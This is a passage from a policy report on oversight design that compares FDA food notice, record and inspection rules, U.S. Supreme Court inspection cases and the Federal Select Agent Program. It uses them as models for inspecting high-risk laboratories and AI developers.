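Another way to reduce the number of notices is to let one notice cover several activities. The British authorities sometimes accept a single notification for a connected programme of work. This resembles the annual report that some food importers wanted, but it suits laboratories better because related experiments often share the same organism and hazards, whereas someone could poison any one of a hundred identical lorryloads of food.

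### When notice becomes a licence

The main difference between a notice requirement and a licence is what happens if officials do nothing. A shipment of food with a valid notice can continue unless someone stops it, and a first class 2 project may begin on day 45 if HSE has not objected. Both are notice requirements, even though officials can object. *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* forbid class 3 and 4 work until the laboratory has written consent. HSE is supposed to decide within 90 days, but the laboratory must still wait if HSE misses the deadline, so this is a licence even though the process begins with a "notification".

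Officials can also require a laboratory that has given notice to wait for permission in particular cases. If they ask a British laboratory for further information, the same regulations allow the laboratory only to store or destroy the organisms until officials agree in writing that work may go ahead. HSE could use this power occasionally, to resolve a doubt about a freezer or an air filter. If it sent questions to every class 2 laboratory, all of them would in practice need permission.

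The food rule changes in a similar way after a refusal. The FDA must review the new notice and find that it meets the requirements before releasing the food, so the importer can no longer treat the lack of a response as permission. The approval applies only to the notice and does not certify that the shrimp is safe.

A laboratory that gives notice of later class 2 work can start once the authorities acknowledge it, but it can also ask for a written agreement, which they must decide on within 45 days. Some laboratories may prefer to wait for the agreement, for example before buying expensive equipment.

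The choice between notice and a licence also determines what happens when officials fall behind. If half of HSE's specialists left, class 2 projects would go ahead on schedule with less scrutiny, or none, while class 3 and 4 projects would have to wait. A delay of several months can lose a research team its funding or hold up work on a vaccine. Such delays seem excessive for low-risk work but are easier to justify for a virus that could start an epidemic. The US select agent rules likewise require approval before laboratories transfer listed pathogens or carry out certain restricted experiments.

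## Keeping records and opening them to inspectors

Advance notice helps officials stop a dangerous shipment before it enters the country. If people have already eaten the food, officials need to find out where it came from and who else bought it. Section 306 of the Bioterrorism Act requires food businesses to keep records for this purpose, but the FDA may read them only when it suspects a serious danger.

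### One step back and one step forward

Under the U.S. Code's *Maintenance and inspection of records*, the FDA may require anyone who makes, packs, transports, distributes, stores or imports food to record the food's immediate previous source and immediate next recipient. Farms and restaurants are exempt.

The FDA set out the details in the Federal Register's *Establishment and Maintenance of Records* (2004). For each delivery, a business must record the supplier, the transporter, the date, the quantity and the type of food. The type must be specific, such as "romaine lettuce" rather than "lettuce". The business must do the same for each shipment it sends out. Manufacturers, processors and packers must also record the lot number, which identifies a production batch, if there is one. Shops need not record who their customers are. Shops with ten or fewer full-time staff need not keep these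 records, but they must hand over any they have.

Congress barred the FDA from requiring businesses to keep the records for more than two years. Businesses may store them on paper or electronically, on site or somewhere reasonably accessible. If the FDA officially requests the records, businesses must produce them as soon as possible and within 24 hours, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

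### The suspicion test

As enacted in 2002, section 306 let officials read the records only if the FDA reasonably believed that a food was adulterated and that it threatened serious harm or death to people or animals. "Adulterated" is a legal term that includes contaminated food and food from unsanitary premises. A batch of bread with harmless specks of dirt in it would not have met this test, because it did not threaten serious harm.

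An officer who meets the test must show credentials and give the business written notice. The officer can then copy all records about the food that would help the FDA decide whether the danger is real, wherever the business keeps them. The statute leaves the judgment to the FDA, though constitutional limits on reading business records still apply.

The Food Safety Modernization Act widened this power in 2011 to cover records about other food that officials reasonably believe is likely to be affected in a similar way. If salmonella turns up in a factory's peanut butter, they can read the records for biscuits from the same production line before anyone has tested the biscuits.

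The 2011 law also added a second test. The FDA can read the records if it believes there is a reasonable probability that a food will cause serious harm or death, even if the food is not adulterated. For example, a clean biscuit that contains milk could kill a child with a milk allergy if the label doesn't mention the milk.

Both tests still start with a particular food, so Section 306 does not let an official visit a warehouse and ask for its delivery records just to see whether it keeps any.

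### Tracing a bag of salad

Suppose several people fall ill after eating bagged salad from one shop, and the FDA has enough evidence to meet the test. The shop's records show that a wholesaler delivered the bags on Monday. The wholesaler had received the same salad from a packing plant the previous Thursday and Friday. The wholesaler does not have to record lot numbers, so it cannot tell which delivery the shop's bags came from.

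The packer does use lot numbers. Thursday's delivery was lot 41, with lettuce from three farms, and Friday's was lot 42, with lettuce from four others. Investigators must now check seven farms, although the contaminated lettuce may have come from only one.

The packer's records also let officials trace the salad forward. Each lot went to five other wholesalers, so officials who don't know the lot must contact ten more businesses instead of five. Those wholesalers name the shops they supplied, and the shops clear their shelves. The shops have no list of customers, so officials have to warn the public about bags already taken home.

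Each business may take up to 24 hours to answer, and investigators do not know whom to ask next until it does. The shop, the wholesaler and the packer answer one after another, and then the other wholesalers can all answer at the same time. Identifying every shop could therefore take four days, even if everybody obeys the law.

An outbreak in the summer of 2026 involved the same process on a larger scale. A parasite called Cyclospora sickened people who had eaten at Taco Bell restaurants in five states, according to the FDA's *Investigation of 5-State Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026). The Daily Hornet's *Taco Bell Lettuce Linked to Cyclospora Outbreak in 5 States* (2026) reported that the agency had counted 1,644 of these people by 16 July, and that 90 per cent of those whose meals Michigan analysed had reported eating iceberg lettuce.

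Officials traced the outbreak back to a single supplier of lettuce from Mexico, according to Aubrey and Husted's *Iceberg lettuce at Taco Bell linked to cyclospora outbreak in 5 states* (2026). The company, Taylor Farms, said the trace pointed to one independent farm. The lettuce had also gone well beyond Taco Bell restaurants. The recall notice covered products sold in 27 states, according to The Western Journal's *Authorities Identify Source of Nationwide Cyclospora Outbreak* (2026).

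This trail began at restaurants and ended on a Mexican farm. Section 306 exempts restaurants and farms, and the FDA's rule does not apply to foreign businesses operating outside the United States. So investigators presumably relied on records that the restaurants and the farm kept for their own reasons.

Bill Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, says the trace took weeks, largely because the records between the packer and the restaurants probably lacked a matching lot code. Marler, a lawyer who represents many of the victims, does not claim to have seen the records. The investigation was also slow because symptoms usually start about a week after infection and standard stool tests do not cover Cyclospora. Delivery records are of little use until investigators know which food to trace, and Michigan interviewed more than 1,000 people, according to Goodman and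 McPhillips (2026), in *Iceberg lettuce sold at Taco Bell linked to cyclospora outbreak*.

### Forty products, five full traces

The inspector general who tested the FDA's register had already tested these records. In 2007 investigators bought 40 products, four each of ten foods such as eggs, flour and bottled water, in four metropolitan areas. They asked each shop who had supplied the product, then asked that supplier the same question, and continued until they reached a farm, the border or a business that could not answer.

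The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009) traced only five products through every stage. Three were cartons of eggs that had gone straight from a farm to a shop, and the others were a yogurt and a bottle of water. To count as traced, a product had to be identifiable at every business that handled it, and its lot could contain food from no more than ten farms.

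For another 31 products, investigators could identify the businesses that had probably handled them, but could not trace the specific item. One grain store did not know whose wheat had gone into a bag of flour, so it listed every farm that had supplied it during the previous harvest. Tracing failed completely for a tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of juice and a second bottle of water. The tomato's distributor had kept no record of its purchases, and the ice maker had gone out of business.

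Most of the gaps in lot information were legal. Only two of the 38 manufacturers, processors and packers that investigators interviewed had failed to record lot information that existed. The rule did not require wholesalers, warehouses or shops to record it. None of the 21 shops did, and neither did 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and warehouses. Six of the 40 products investigators bought had no lot information on them, and some processors mixed crops from more than 100 farms. Much of this food would have been untraceable even if every business had obeyed the rule.

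Of the 118 businesses that had to keep records, 70 (59 per cent) could not give all the required contact details for their suppliers, buyers and transporters. This figure overstates the problem, because a missing telephone number counted as a failure and only six businesses provided nothing. A quarter of the managers who answered the question did not know about the requirements, although the rule had applied to all of them for less than a year.

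The results do not represent the whole food supply. Investigators chose lesser-known brands where they could, which may have made tracing harder. But they also replaced three shops that did not respond, which may have made the results look better.

### The traceability rule

The inspector general recommended also requiring wholesalers, warehouses and shops to record lot information. In 2011 Congress told the FDA to require better records for high-risk foods, and the agency finished the Food Traceability Rule in November 2022. It covers leafy greens, shell eggs, nut butters, and some cheeses and seafood. It also applies to many farms and restaurants, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service.

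Businesses must record set details at certain points, such as when they ship, receive or process a listed food. They must give the FDA this information within 24 hours of a request, or within another reasonable time the FDA agrees to. The main addition is a traceability lot code, which the first packer assigns and later businesses must include in their records. In the salad example, the shop and the wholesaler would have known that the bags came from lot 41. Officials would have had three farms to check and five other wholesalers to contact.

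Better records can also help businesses that did nothing wrong. In earlier romaine lettuce outbreaks, companies with no connection to the contamination had to hold or recall products because nobody could identify the source, according to the National Law Review's *From Farm to Fork* (2026).

The FDA cannot yet enforce the rule. Businesses originally had to comply by 20 January 2026, about four months before the first Taco Bell illnesses. In August 2025 the FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025) proposed moving the date to 20 July 2028. The agency explained that even well-prepared businesses depend on accurate data from their supply-chain partners, who may not be ready. Congress then barred the agency from spending money to enforce the rule before that date, and the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain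 Foods* confirms that the agency will comply.

The working date is therefore 20 July 2028, seventeen years after Congress ordered the rule. It depends partly on a restriction in a funding law, and Marler wrote in November 2026 that Congress had until 11 December to decide whether to renew it. The same provision directs the FDA to look for "additional flexibilities" in lot-level tracking. The rule itself excuses shops and restaurants that sell up to $250,000 of food a year, and draft guidance from October 2026 would extend this to those that sell up to $1 million, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Proposes Enforcement Discretion for Small Retailers and Restaurants* (2026).

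Marler argues that the lot code is the only part of the rule that speeds up a trace. The inspector general's exercise partly supports him, since missing lot information was the most common obstacle. But a code would not have supplied the missing addresses or separated wheat that a mill had already mixed. Exempting a wholesaler from keeping codes also does more damage than exempting a small café. If the café has no codes, investigators may be able to start from another restaurant that served the same lettuce, but a wholesaler without codes interrupts the trace for all its customers.

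### Records that section 306 leaves out

Section 306 excludes six kinds of information, all of which a laboratory inspector would miss:

| Excluded information | What its equivalent could show in a laboratory |
|---|---|
| Recipes | The method for growing or altering an organism, and whether it is riskier than the laboratory declared |
| Financial data | Who is paying for the work, and whether the laboratory has bought equipment that does not fit its stated purpose |
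| Pricing data | Whether a customer paid far more than usual, perhaps to avoid questions |
| Personnel data | Who could enter the room, what training they had and whether anyone had fallen ill |
| Research data | What the laboratory made, how much of it and how it behaved |
| Sales data, except for shipments | Who ordered a dangerous organism but never received it |

Research data matters most because pathogens multiply. If a warehouse receives 100 cases of soup and ships 90, ten should be left. A laboratory can receive one vial of bacteria, send one to another laboratory and still have fifty in the freezer, even though its shipping records balance. To find out how much the staff had grown, altered or destroyed, an inspector would need their notebooks and stock lists. A proposed logbook for pathogen sales would record who bought an organism, but not what the buyer did with it.

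If a vial disappears, for example, personnel data would help an inspector find out who was responsible by showing who could open the freezer that week. In the anthrax case, shipping records could have led investigators to the army institute, but not to the scientist whom the Justice Department blamed.

The two-year limit would also be too short for laboratories. It suits food, because people eat most of it soon, but laboratories had been sharing the Ames strain for much of the twenty years before the anthrax letters. If staff had thrown away records after two years, most of those transfers would have been undocumented by the time the letters were sent.

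There are good reasons to protect this information. A company can lose its advantage if a competitor learns its methods, and employees have a right to some privacy. Research data can also be dangerous. If an inspector copies instructions for making a virus more contagious, someone could steal the copy.

Congress protected information in two ways in section 306. It denied the FDA access to some information, and it let the agency see the rest but required it to prevent unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets and confidential information. The second approach suits laboratories better. For the most dangerous methods, a law could let inspectors read the documents on the premises without taking copies. The exclusions in section 306 would not prevent this, because they limit only that section, not the FDA's other powers over records.

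### Reading records before anything goes wrong

The inspector general also recommended that the FDA be able to request records "at any time". It could then run its own tracing exercises and check the records during ordinary inspections. The FDA said it would consider the idea, but the 2011 amendments kept a suspicion test in section 306.

Letting officials see records only when they suspect a problem spares honest businesses from repeated demands and makes it harder for officials to search files in the hope of finding something. But it also means that nobody checks the records until they are urgently needed, so a manager who has never heard of the rule may first learn of it during an outbreak.

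This is a bigger problem for laboratories. Sick customers usually give the FDA grounds to suspect a food, but a laboratory growing far more of a virus than it declared may show no outward sign.

Suppose a laboratory stopped filling in its freezer log a year ago. If inspectors needed grounds for suspicion to see records, they would have no reason to ask for the log until a vial went missing, and by then the log would not show who had taken the vial. With routine access, an inspector could ask for last month's entries, find them blank and have the laboratory count its vials.

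A law could let inspectors see stock lists and door logs at any time, but require a specific concern before they read notebooks or medical records. It would also need a shorter deadline for producing records than the 24 hours that food businesses get, since a day is long enough for a laboratory to fill in a blank logbook after the request.

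## Entering and inspecting premises

If a laboratory's freezer log is blank, an inspector has to enter the room to count the vials. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits inspectors' power to enter, because it forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. Staffing limits how often they can visit, and the FDA has been short of inspectors for years.

### A warrant without suspicion

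On 11 September 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, asked whether anyone had complained about it. Nobody had, but the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, because the law did not mention warrants, and Barlow refused to let the inspector into the working area. About three months later the government obtained a court order, but Barlow refused entry again and went to court himself.

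In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three for a business owner who had refused to admit an inspector. If an owner refuses entry, the inspector must get a warrant or its equivalent. But the Court made this kind of warrant easy to obtain, because the agency does not have to suspect a violation. It can show a judge that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often it wants to visit each group. The majority was mainly concerned that, without a warrant requirement, inspectors in the field could decide for themselves whom to search and when.

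The government objected that owners would hide hazards while the inspector obtained a warrant. The Court replied that most owners would consent, and that a judge could issue a warrant without telling the business, so the inspector could return unannounced. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought routine safety inspections were reasonable without a warrant. He also objected that the majority had required warrants but let judges issue them without evidence of wrongdoing.

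The ruling allows routine visits to laboratories that have done nothing wrong. A law could, for example, have inspectors visit every level 4 laboratory twice a year and a randomly chosen tenth of level 3 laboratories. It should also let them get a warrant before the first visit if they expect a refusal, since a laboratory could empty a freezer in much less than three months. The warrant would have to describe the documents they may read, because the Court wanted particular care in searches of records.

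### Inspections without a warrant

Around noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart and sold the pieces. They asked for his licence and for the "police book" in which New York required him to list vehicles and parts. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from the cars and parts in the yard, and a police computer showed that some were stolen. Burger argued that the courts should exclude this evidence because the officers had no warrant.

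The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that people who enter a "closely regulated" industry know that inspectors will come, so they can expect less privacy. The government still has to meet three conditions:

| Condition | How New York met it | What a laboratory law would need |
|---|---|---|
| The rules serve a substantial government interest | Car theft cost New Yorkers more than $225 million in 1976 | A danger such as an epidemic, which is easier to defend than the cost of car theft |
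| Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the rules to work | Stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly, so surprise is crucial | Reasons to think that staff could hide a violation while inspectors sought a warrant |
| The law does the job of a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting inspectors' discretion | Officers could come only in business hours and examine only the required records and the vehicles and parts they covered | Limits on visiting hours, rooms and documents, and preferably a rule for choosing which laboratory to visit |

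Some laboratory inspections would meet the second condition more easily than others. Staff can destroy an undeclared vial in a steam steriliser in about an hour, but they cannot rebuild a faulty ventilation system that quickly. A law might therefore allow surprise counts of dangerous stocks but require a warrant for a full survey of the building if the owner objects.

An inspection programme can fail the third condition even where the industry qualifies. A court struck down one set of cannabis inspection rules because they left officers too much discretion, according to *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* by Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against such searches. State constitutions can also be stricter than the federal one. Five years after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Burger, New York's highest court rejected the exception for closely regulated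 industries under the state's own constitution. A state that wanted to inspect laboratories would have to check its rules against both the federal constitution and its own.

### A chance to object

Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, vehicles and payments, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners sued in 2003, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 2015.

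In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, Sotomayor (2015) wrote for the majority that the city could not punish motel owners for refusing to show their registers without first giving them a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. The vote was five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep a register, and the ruling did not change it.

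The procedure the Court had in mind is not very burdensome. A police officer can fill in a subpoena, a written demand for the register, without suspecting a violation. Most owners will comply, but one who thinks the officer is harassing the hotel can ask a judge to cancel the demand. If the officer reasonably suspects tampering, he or she can guard the register until the hearing.

This affects how quickly officials can demand laboratory records. A law could require staff to produce a freezer log within an hour, but it would normally have to let them object before officials could punish them for refusing. If inspectors feared that someone would fill in missing entries in the meantime, they could seal the log or a copy. Requiring records immediately, without any review, is legally risky. The Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, agreed with a lower court's reasoning for blocking a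 Texas law that let the state's attorney general demand company records at once.

A closely regulated business may not get even this chance to object. Libation Law Blog's *The Fourth Amendment Walks Into a Bar* (2026) quotes another appeals court as saying that in such an industry the government may need neither a warrant nor a prior review. A new inspection law would therefore give officials much more power if the courts treated laboratories as closely regulated.

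### Can a new field be closely regulated?

By 2015 the Supreme Court had put only four industries in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Lower courts disagree about what else belongs there.

The best argument for including a new field comes from *Burger*. The majority repeated an earlier warning that if long regulation were the only test, the government could never inspect an emerging and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. New York had begun to regulate car dismantlers only in 1973 and added inspections in 1979. The majority gave more weight to whether the rules were so comprehensive that owners would necessarily expect inspections. But it also relied on history, since the city had inspected ordinary junk shops for at least 140 years and car dismantling was a new branch of the same trade. A similar long-regulated predecessor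 would be hard to find for AI development.

Justice William Brennan replied in his dissent that the junkyard rules were too limited to amount to close regulation. Burger had to register, pay a fee, display his registration, keep a record book and admit inspectors. New York City imposed similar or stricter rules on many other businesses, from bowling alleys to laundries. Brennan called it "obvious bootstrapping" to count the inspections themselves as part of that regulation.

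In *Patel*, the majority moved partway towards his position. Hotels needed licences, collected taxes and had to meet sanitary standards, but Sotomayor held that if such general rules were enough, almost any business would count as closely regulated. She added that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The Buckeye Institute's *Amicus Brief in Johnson v Smith* (2023) treats that phrase as a separate test that every industry must meet to qualify. The institute was arguing for limits on inspections, and the phrase can also be read as a description of what the four industries had in common.

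It filed the brief in a case about a dog-training kennel in Kansas. State law allowed unannounced inspections and gave the owners 30 minutes to make the premises available. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back to a trial court to decide whether kennels were closely regulated. The trial court considered how long and how extensively kennels had been regulated, what other states did, and the danger to the public. According to a summary on animallaw.info, it found 34 years of regulation insufficient and noted that only nine other states had similar inspections.

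The Kansas law had also treated anyone who accepted a licence as consenting to searches, but this did not save it. Writing consent into a laboratory's licence may therefore not avoid the problem. Hawkins explains in *A New Federal Ruling May Reshape How Kansas Conducts Inspections* that inspectors can still make a first inspection, follow up a complaint or get a warrant.

In November 2025 another appeals court upheld Maine's rule that commercial lobster boats must carry trackers that operate whenever they are in the water, according to Casemine's *Thompson v. Wilson*. The ruling settles less than it seems to because the lobstermen had already conceded that theirs was a closely regulated industry, as the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) notes. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief, Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026) asked a third appeals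 court to reject what the Chamber considers too broad a reading of the exception.

Laboratories that hold select agents seem to have the strongest case for inclusion. They need permission to operate, their staff undergo background checks, and the danger is obvious. Their licensing system is younger than the Kansas kennel rules, but a court that weighed danger heavily could overlook that. A laboratory that only had to file a registration form would be a much weaker candidate, however dangerous its work. For AI developers, a court would also have to decide whether the risk to the public was clear and significant, which experts still dispute.

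The fewer rules a legislature imposes on laboratories, the harder it will be to defend inspections without a warrant. A legislature that prefers light regulation could avoid much of the uncertainty by writing a warrant procedure into the law from the start. If *Barlow's* is a fair guide, inspectors would seldom need to use it.

### What Congress asked of food inspectors

A legal right to enter premises is of little use without inspectors to exercise it. In 2011 the Food Safety Modernization Act required the FDA to inspect each high-risk domestic food facility within five years and then at least every three years. It required the FDA to inspect other domestic facilities within seven years and then at least every five. The FDA identifies high-risk facilities using factors such as recalls, outbreaks and past violations.

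*FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares these targets with the FDA's record. The FDA nearly met them in fiscal years 2018 and 2019 and then fell far behind. In 2021 it made no attempt to inspect 49 per cent of the high-risk facilities that were due for inspection and nearly 74 per cent of the others. In 2023, 22,414 facilities were due, including some left over from earlier years. Investigators inspected 7,590, tried unsuccessfully to inspect 3,481, and made no attempt to inspect the remaining 11,343.

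The FDA would need about 17,300 visits a year to inspect the roughly 17,000 high-risk domestic facilities every three years and the 58,000 others every five. From 2018 to 2023 the average was 8,353, including visits by state inspectors working for the FDA and visits that failed. The FDA blamed the shortfall on a 35-day government shutdown and the COVID-19 pandemic, which did make it worse, but the workload would be heavy in any year.

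In July 2024 the FDA had 432 investigators to inspect food facilities in the US and abroad. Nearly a quarter of them were already eligible to retire, and training a replacement takes about two years. Responding to outbreaks also takes staff away from routine inspections, which are meant to prevent later outbreaks.

The target for foreign inspections was far more ambitious. Congress told the FDA to inspect at least 600 foreign facilities in the first year and to double the number annually for five years, which the FDA read as a lasting target of 19,200 a year. The FDA averaged 917 inspections a year, with a high of 1,727 in 2019 and only 64 in 2021. At an average of $38,700 a visit, meeting the target would cost about $743 million a year.

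FDA officials call the target unrealistic. In 2023 they calculated that 4,695 foreign inspections a year would be best when combined with other safety measures, but the agency lacked the staff to do that many too. They did not send the analysis to Congress. GAO recommended that Congress ask for such an analysis and consider changing the target.

State inspectors provide some of the missing capacity, and carried out about a third of the routine inspections in GAO's figures. Agri-Pulse's *FDA has not met food inspection targets since 2018* puts their share at half for food processing plants, and says the FDA had recently given state and local programmes about $34 million for inspection work. Officials were already warning states to expect less funding. If it falls, the FDA will have to replace those inspectors or accept fewer visits. A laboratory inspectorate could also use state staff, but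 few states are likely to employ people who can judge work with dangerous viruses or the training of an AI model.

### How long a violation can go unseen

A simple calculation shows how much an inspection programme can hope to catch:

average interval = number of sites ÷ inspections per year

GAO counted about 75,000 domestic and 125,000 foreign facilities subject to inspection. Nearly one in three domestic visits ended without an inspection, usually because the facility was not operating that day or had closed, so inspectors completed roughly 5,700 inspections a year.

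| Facilities | Inspections per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, including failed visits | 8,353 | 9 years |
| Domestic, completed visits only | about 5,700 | 13 years |
| Foreign, actual average | 917 | 136 years |
| Foreign, at the number the FDA thought best | 4,695 | 27 years |
| Foreign, at the target from Congress | 19,200 | 6.5 years |

These are averages over a period that includes the pandemic. High-risk facilities should get more visits than the average suggests, so others get fewer.

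Infrequent inspections will usually miss brief violations, though they can find lasting neglect. If an inspector is equally likely to arrive at any time, the chance of a visit during a short violation is roughly the violation's length divided by the time between inspections. Suppose a factory's refrigerator is broken for 30 days. With a completed inspection every 13 years, the chance that an inspector comes while it is broken is about 0.6 per cent. At the three-year interval that Congress wanted for high-risk facilities, the chance is still less than 3 per cent. But if the roof leaks for ten years, inspectors have about a three in four chance of visiting during that time, even at the 13-year interval.

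A laboratory inspectorate would have far fewer sites to cover and could visit much more often, but it could still miss a short experiment. If a researcher spends six weeks on a forbidden experiment, an annual inspection has about a one in nine chance of falling within those weeks. Inspectors would have to come every 12 weeks to have an even chance of visiting during the experiment. If they recognised such experiments only half the time, they would have to come every six weeks to have an even chance of detecting it.

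Records and leftover materials can improve these odds. If the researcher keeps the altered virus in a freezer for two years, at least one annual inspection should occur in that time, though the inspector must still know which vial to test. Door logs and supply orders may also reveal work that has finished. If the penalty is heavy enough, inspections can deter even people who would not have been caught.

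### Announced, unannounced and for-cause visits

The calculation assumes that researchers don't know when the inspector is coming. If they do, they can finish the experiment early or move it to another building, and more frequent visits will help little.

The FDA does not give domestic food facilities notice of routine inspections, but it generally notifies foreign ones. Foreign trips cost more and take more planning, and officials want the factory to be running when they arrive. Notice prevents wasted trips, and fewer than 2 per cent of foreign visits fail. It also gives managers time to clean the floor and repair the refrigerator, which may benefit customers briefly but means the inspector learns less about normal conditions. In 2022, Congress required annual inspections, including unannounced ones, of foreign and domestic plants that make infant formula, whose consumers are unusually vulnerable.

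It would be hard to tell from the FDA's inspection results how much surprise inspections matter, because foreign and domestic factories differ in many ways besides how much warning they get, and those differences could also affect violations. The case for them rests mainly on how easily someone could hide the problem.

Complete surprise is also difficult in a high-containment laboratory. An inspector cannot safely enter a level 4 laboratory without training and protective equipment, and an interruption could endanger someone handling a virus. But she could arrive at the building unannounced, secure the door logs and freezer inventory, which are the easiest evidence to change, and enter the laboratory once staff had made it safe. She could inspect the ventilation system later by appointment, when the engineers who maintain it would be there to answer questions.

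Inspectors can do some checks without a visit. Between 2020 and 2023 the FDA completed 315 remote assessments of food facilities, using records, video calls and footage of the premises. Remote checks may work better for AI than for food, and EU law already lets officials evaluate some AI models. Remote checks work less well when the person filming can choose what to show.

For-cause visits follow a complaint, an accident or another sign of trouble. They can find a violation soon after it starts, however long the average interval between inspections, because someone on the spot has told the authority where to look. Workplace safety law lets employees request an inspection, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Barlow's* that specific evidence of a violation can justify a warrant. A similar right for laboratory staff would cost little, and colleagues are more likely than an outsider to notice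 that an experiment doesn't match its description. Staff who request inspections would need protection from dismissal, and the right would do little to expose a violation that everyone in the laboratory had agreed to hide.

If the complaint suggests a crime, the authority may also need a different warrant. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to let officials use an administrative inspection warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace and required the stronger evidence that police need for a criminal search, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of*. *Burger* lets inspectors use evidence of a crime that they find during a genuine inspection, but if they already suspect a scientist of stealing a pathogen, they would be safer asking for a criminal warrant before entering.

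## Laboratories holding listed pathogens and toxins

A laboratory must get permission before it receives plague bacteria, and inspectors can read its freezer log even if they don't suspect anyone of wrongdoing. These rules are stricter than those for food factories, which can open without the FDA's permission and may then go more than a decade without an inspection. The laboratory rules come from Title II of the Bioterrorism Act, and the Federal Select Agent Program enforces them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. The CDC covers threats to people, and APHIS covers threats to animals and plants.

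### From transfers to possession

The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 included controls on transfers and required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous agents. Only laboratories that sent or received a listed agent had to register.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. Restricted persons include people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs and people in the country unlawfully. The Act also made it a crime to hold a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify, but the government still had no list of who held which agents.

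Congress closed that gap in 2002, in two stages. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, anyone who already held a listed agent had 90 days to notify HHS. The department had 180 days to write interim rules, which would take effect 60 days later. So for several months the new duty on existing holders was simply to register, and licensing began once officials had some idea of who held the agents. A legislature that wanted to license an activity nobody had counted could also require registration first.

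HHS must review its list at least every two years. It considers how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. In 2010 President Barack Obama ordered the departments to identify the agents most open to deliberate misuse that could cause mass casualties or other devastating effects. These became "Tier 1" agents and include those that cause anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. About half of the registered institutions are approved to work with at least one of them.

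### Getting a certificate

A university that wants to study plague bacteria submits an application listing the building, the agents, the work, the rooms and everyone who will have access. It must appoint a responsible official, a staff member with the authority to make colleagues follow the rules. It also needs a security plan, a biosafety plan to protect staff and neighbours from infection, and an incident plan for events such as a theft or a flood.

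An FBI unit then searches government databases for each person's name. This security risk assessment is valid for three years. If someone is a restricted person, the university must deny them access to the plague bacteria. If a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects someone of terrorism, involvement with a violent group or working for a foreign power, HHS decides whether to limit or deny their access. For Tier 1 agents, the university must also assess whether its staff are suitable and keep monitoring whether they remain so.

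In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program refused 18 people and granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had criminal convictions and three used illegal drugs. Four people appealed, and none succeeded. The background check may also discourage unsuitable people from applying, but these figures don't measure that. Because the check is a search of electronic records, a scientist with a clean record and a secret grievance would pass.

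Before the university receives any plague bacteria, inspectors visit to confirm that the rooms match the application and that the university meets the rules. Only after they have confirmed this, the programme issues a certificate that sets out what the university may hold and do.

Approval can take years. The programme had 15 new applications to consider in 2024, two of them dating from 2019. By the end of the year it had approved seven, and applicants had withdrawn two. One successful applicant had waited more than four years, though it may have spent some of that time on its own building work or corrections.

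### Working under the certificate

To get plague bacteria from another laboratory, the university needs the programme's approval before shipment. The programme checks, among other things, that the university has a certificate for that agent. It approved 231 transfers in 2024, and laboratories cancelled 47 of these before shipping anything.

When the vial arrives, the university adds it to an inventory that records the strain, the source, where the vial is and who takes it out. The regulations require it to keep these records, and a log of everyone who enters the rooms, for three years. Inspectors can copy any record related to the regulated work, including the kinds of personnel and research data that section 306 exempts from inspection at food businesses. The inventory covers long-term storage, such as vials in a freezer, but not every culture growing in an incubator.

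The university must amend its registration to add a room, an agent or a line of research. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, about four per institution, and more than half changed the description of approved work. Officials can therefore keep track of laboratories' plans and object to them.

Three kinds of experiment need separate approval. The first gives a select agent resistance to a drug that doctors or vets rely on, where the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. The second inserts the genes for the deadliest toxins into other DNA. The third combines the virus that causes COVID-19 with genes that make the original SARS virus dangerous. The programme received two requests for approval in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both. Making a listed virus spread more easily between people does not need this approval, although a laboratory would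 have to describe that work in its registration.

The university must normally renew its certificate at least every three years, after a comprehensive inspection. If renewals were spread evenly, the programme would approve about 77 a year, but it approved only 21 in 2024. Most certificates may fall due in other years, or some renewals may have been late.

The university must immediately report a missing vial or a finger prick from a contaminated needle. Under the programme, a "release" includes any exposure of a worker and any escape beyond the first barrier, such as a safety cabinet. An outsider would therefore call most releases accidents inside the laboratory.

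### Permission at every stage

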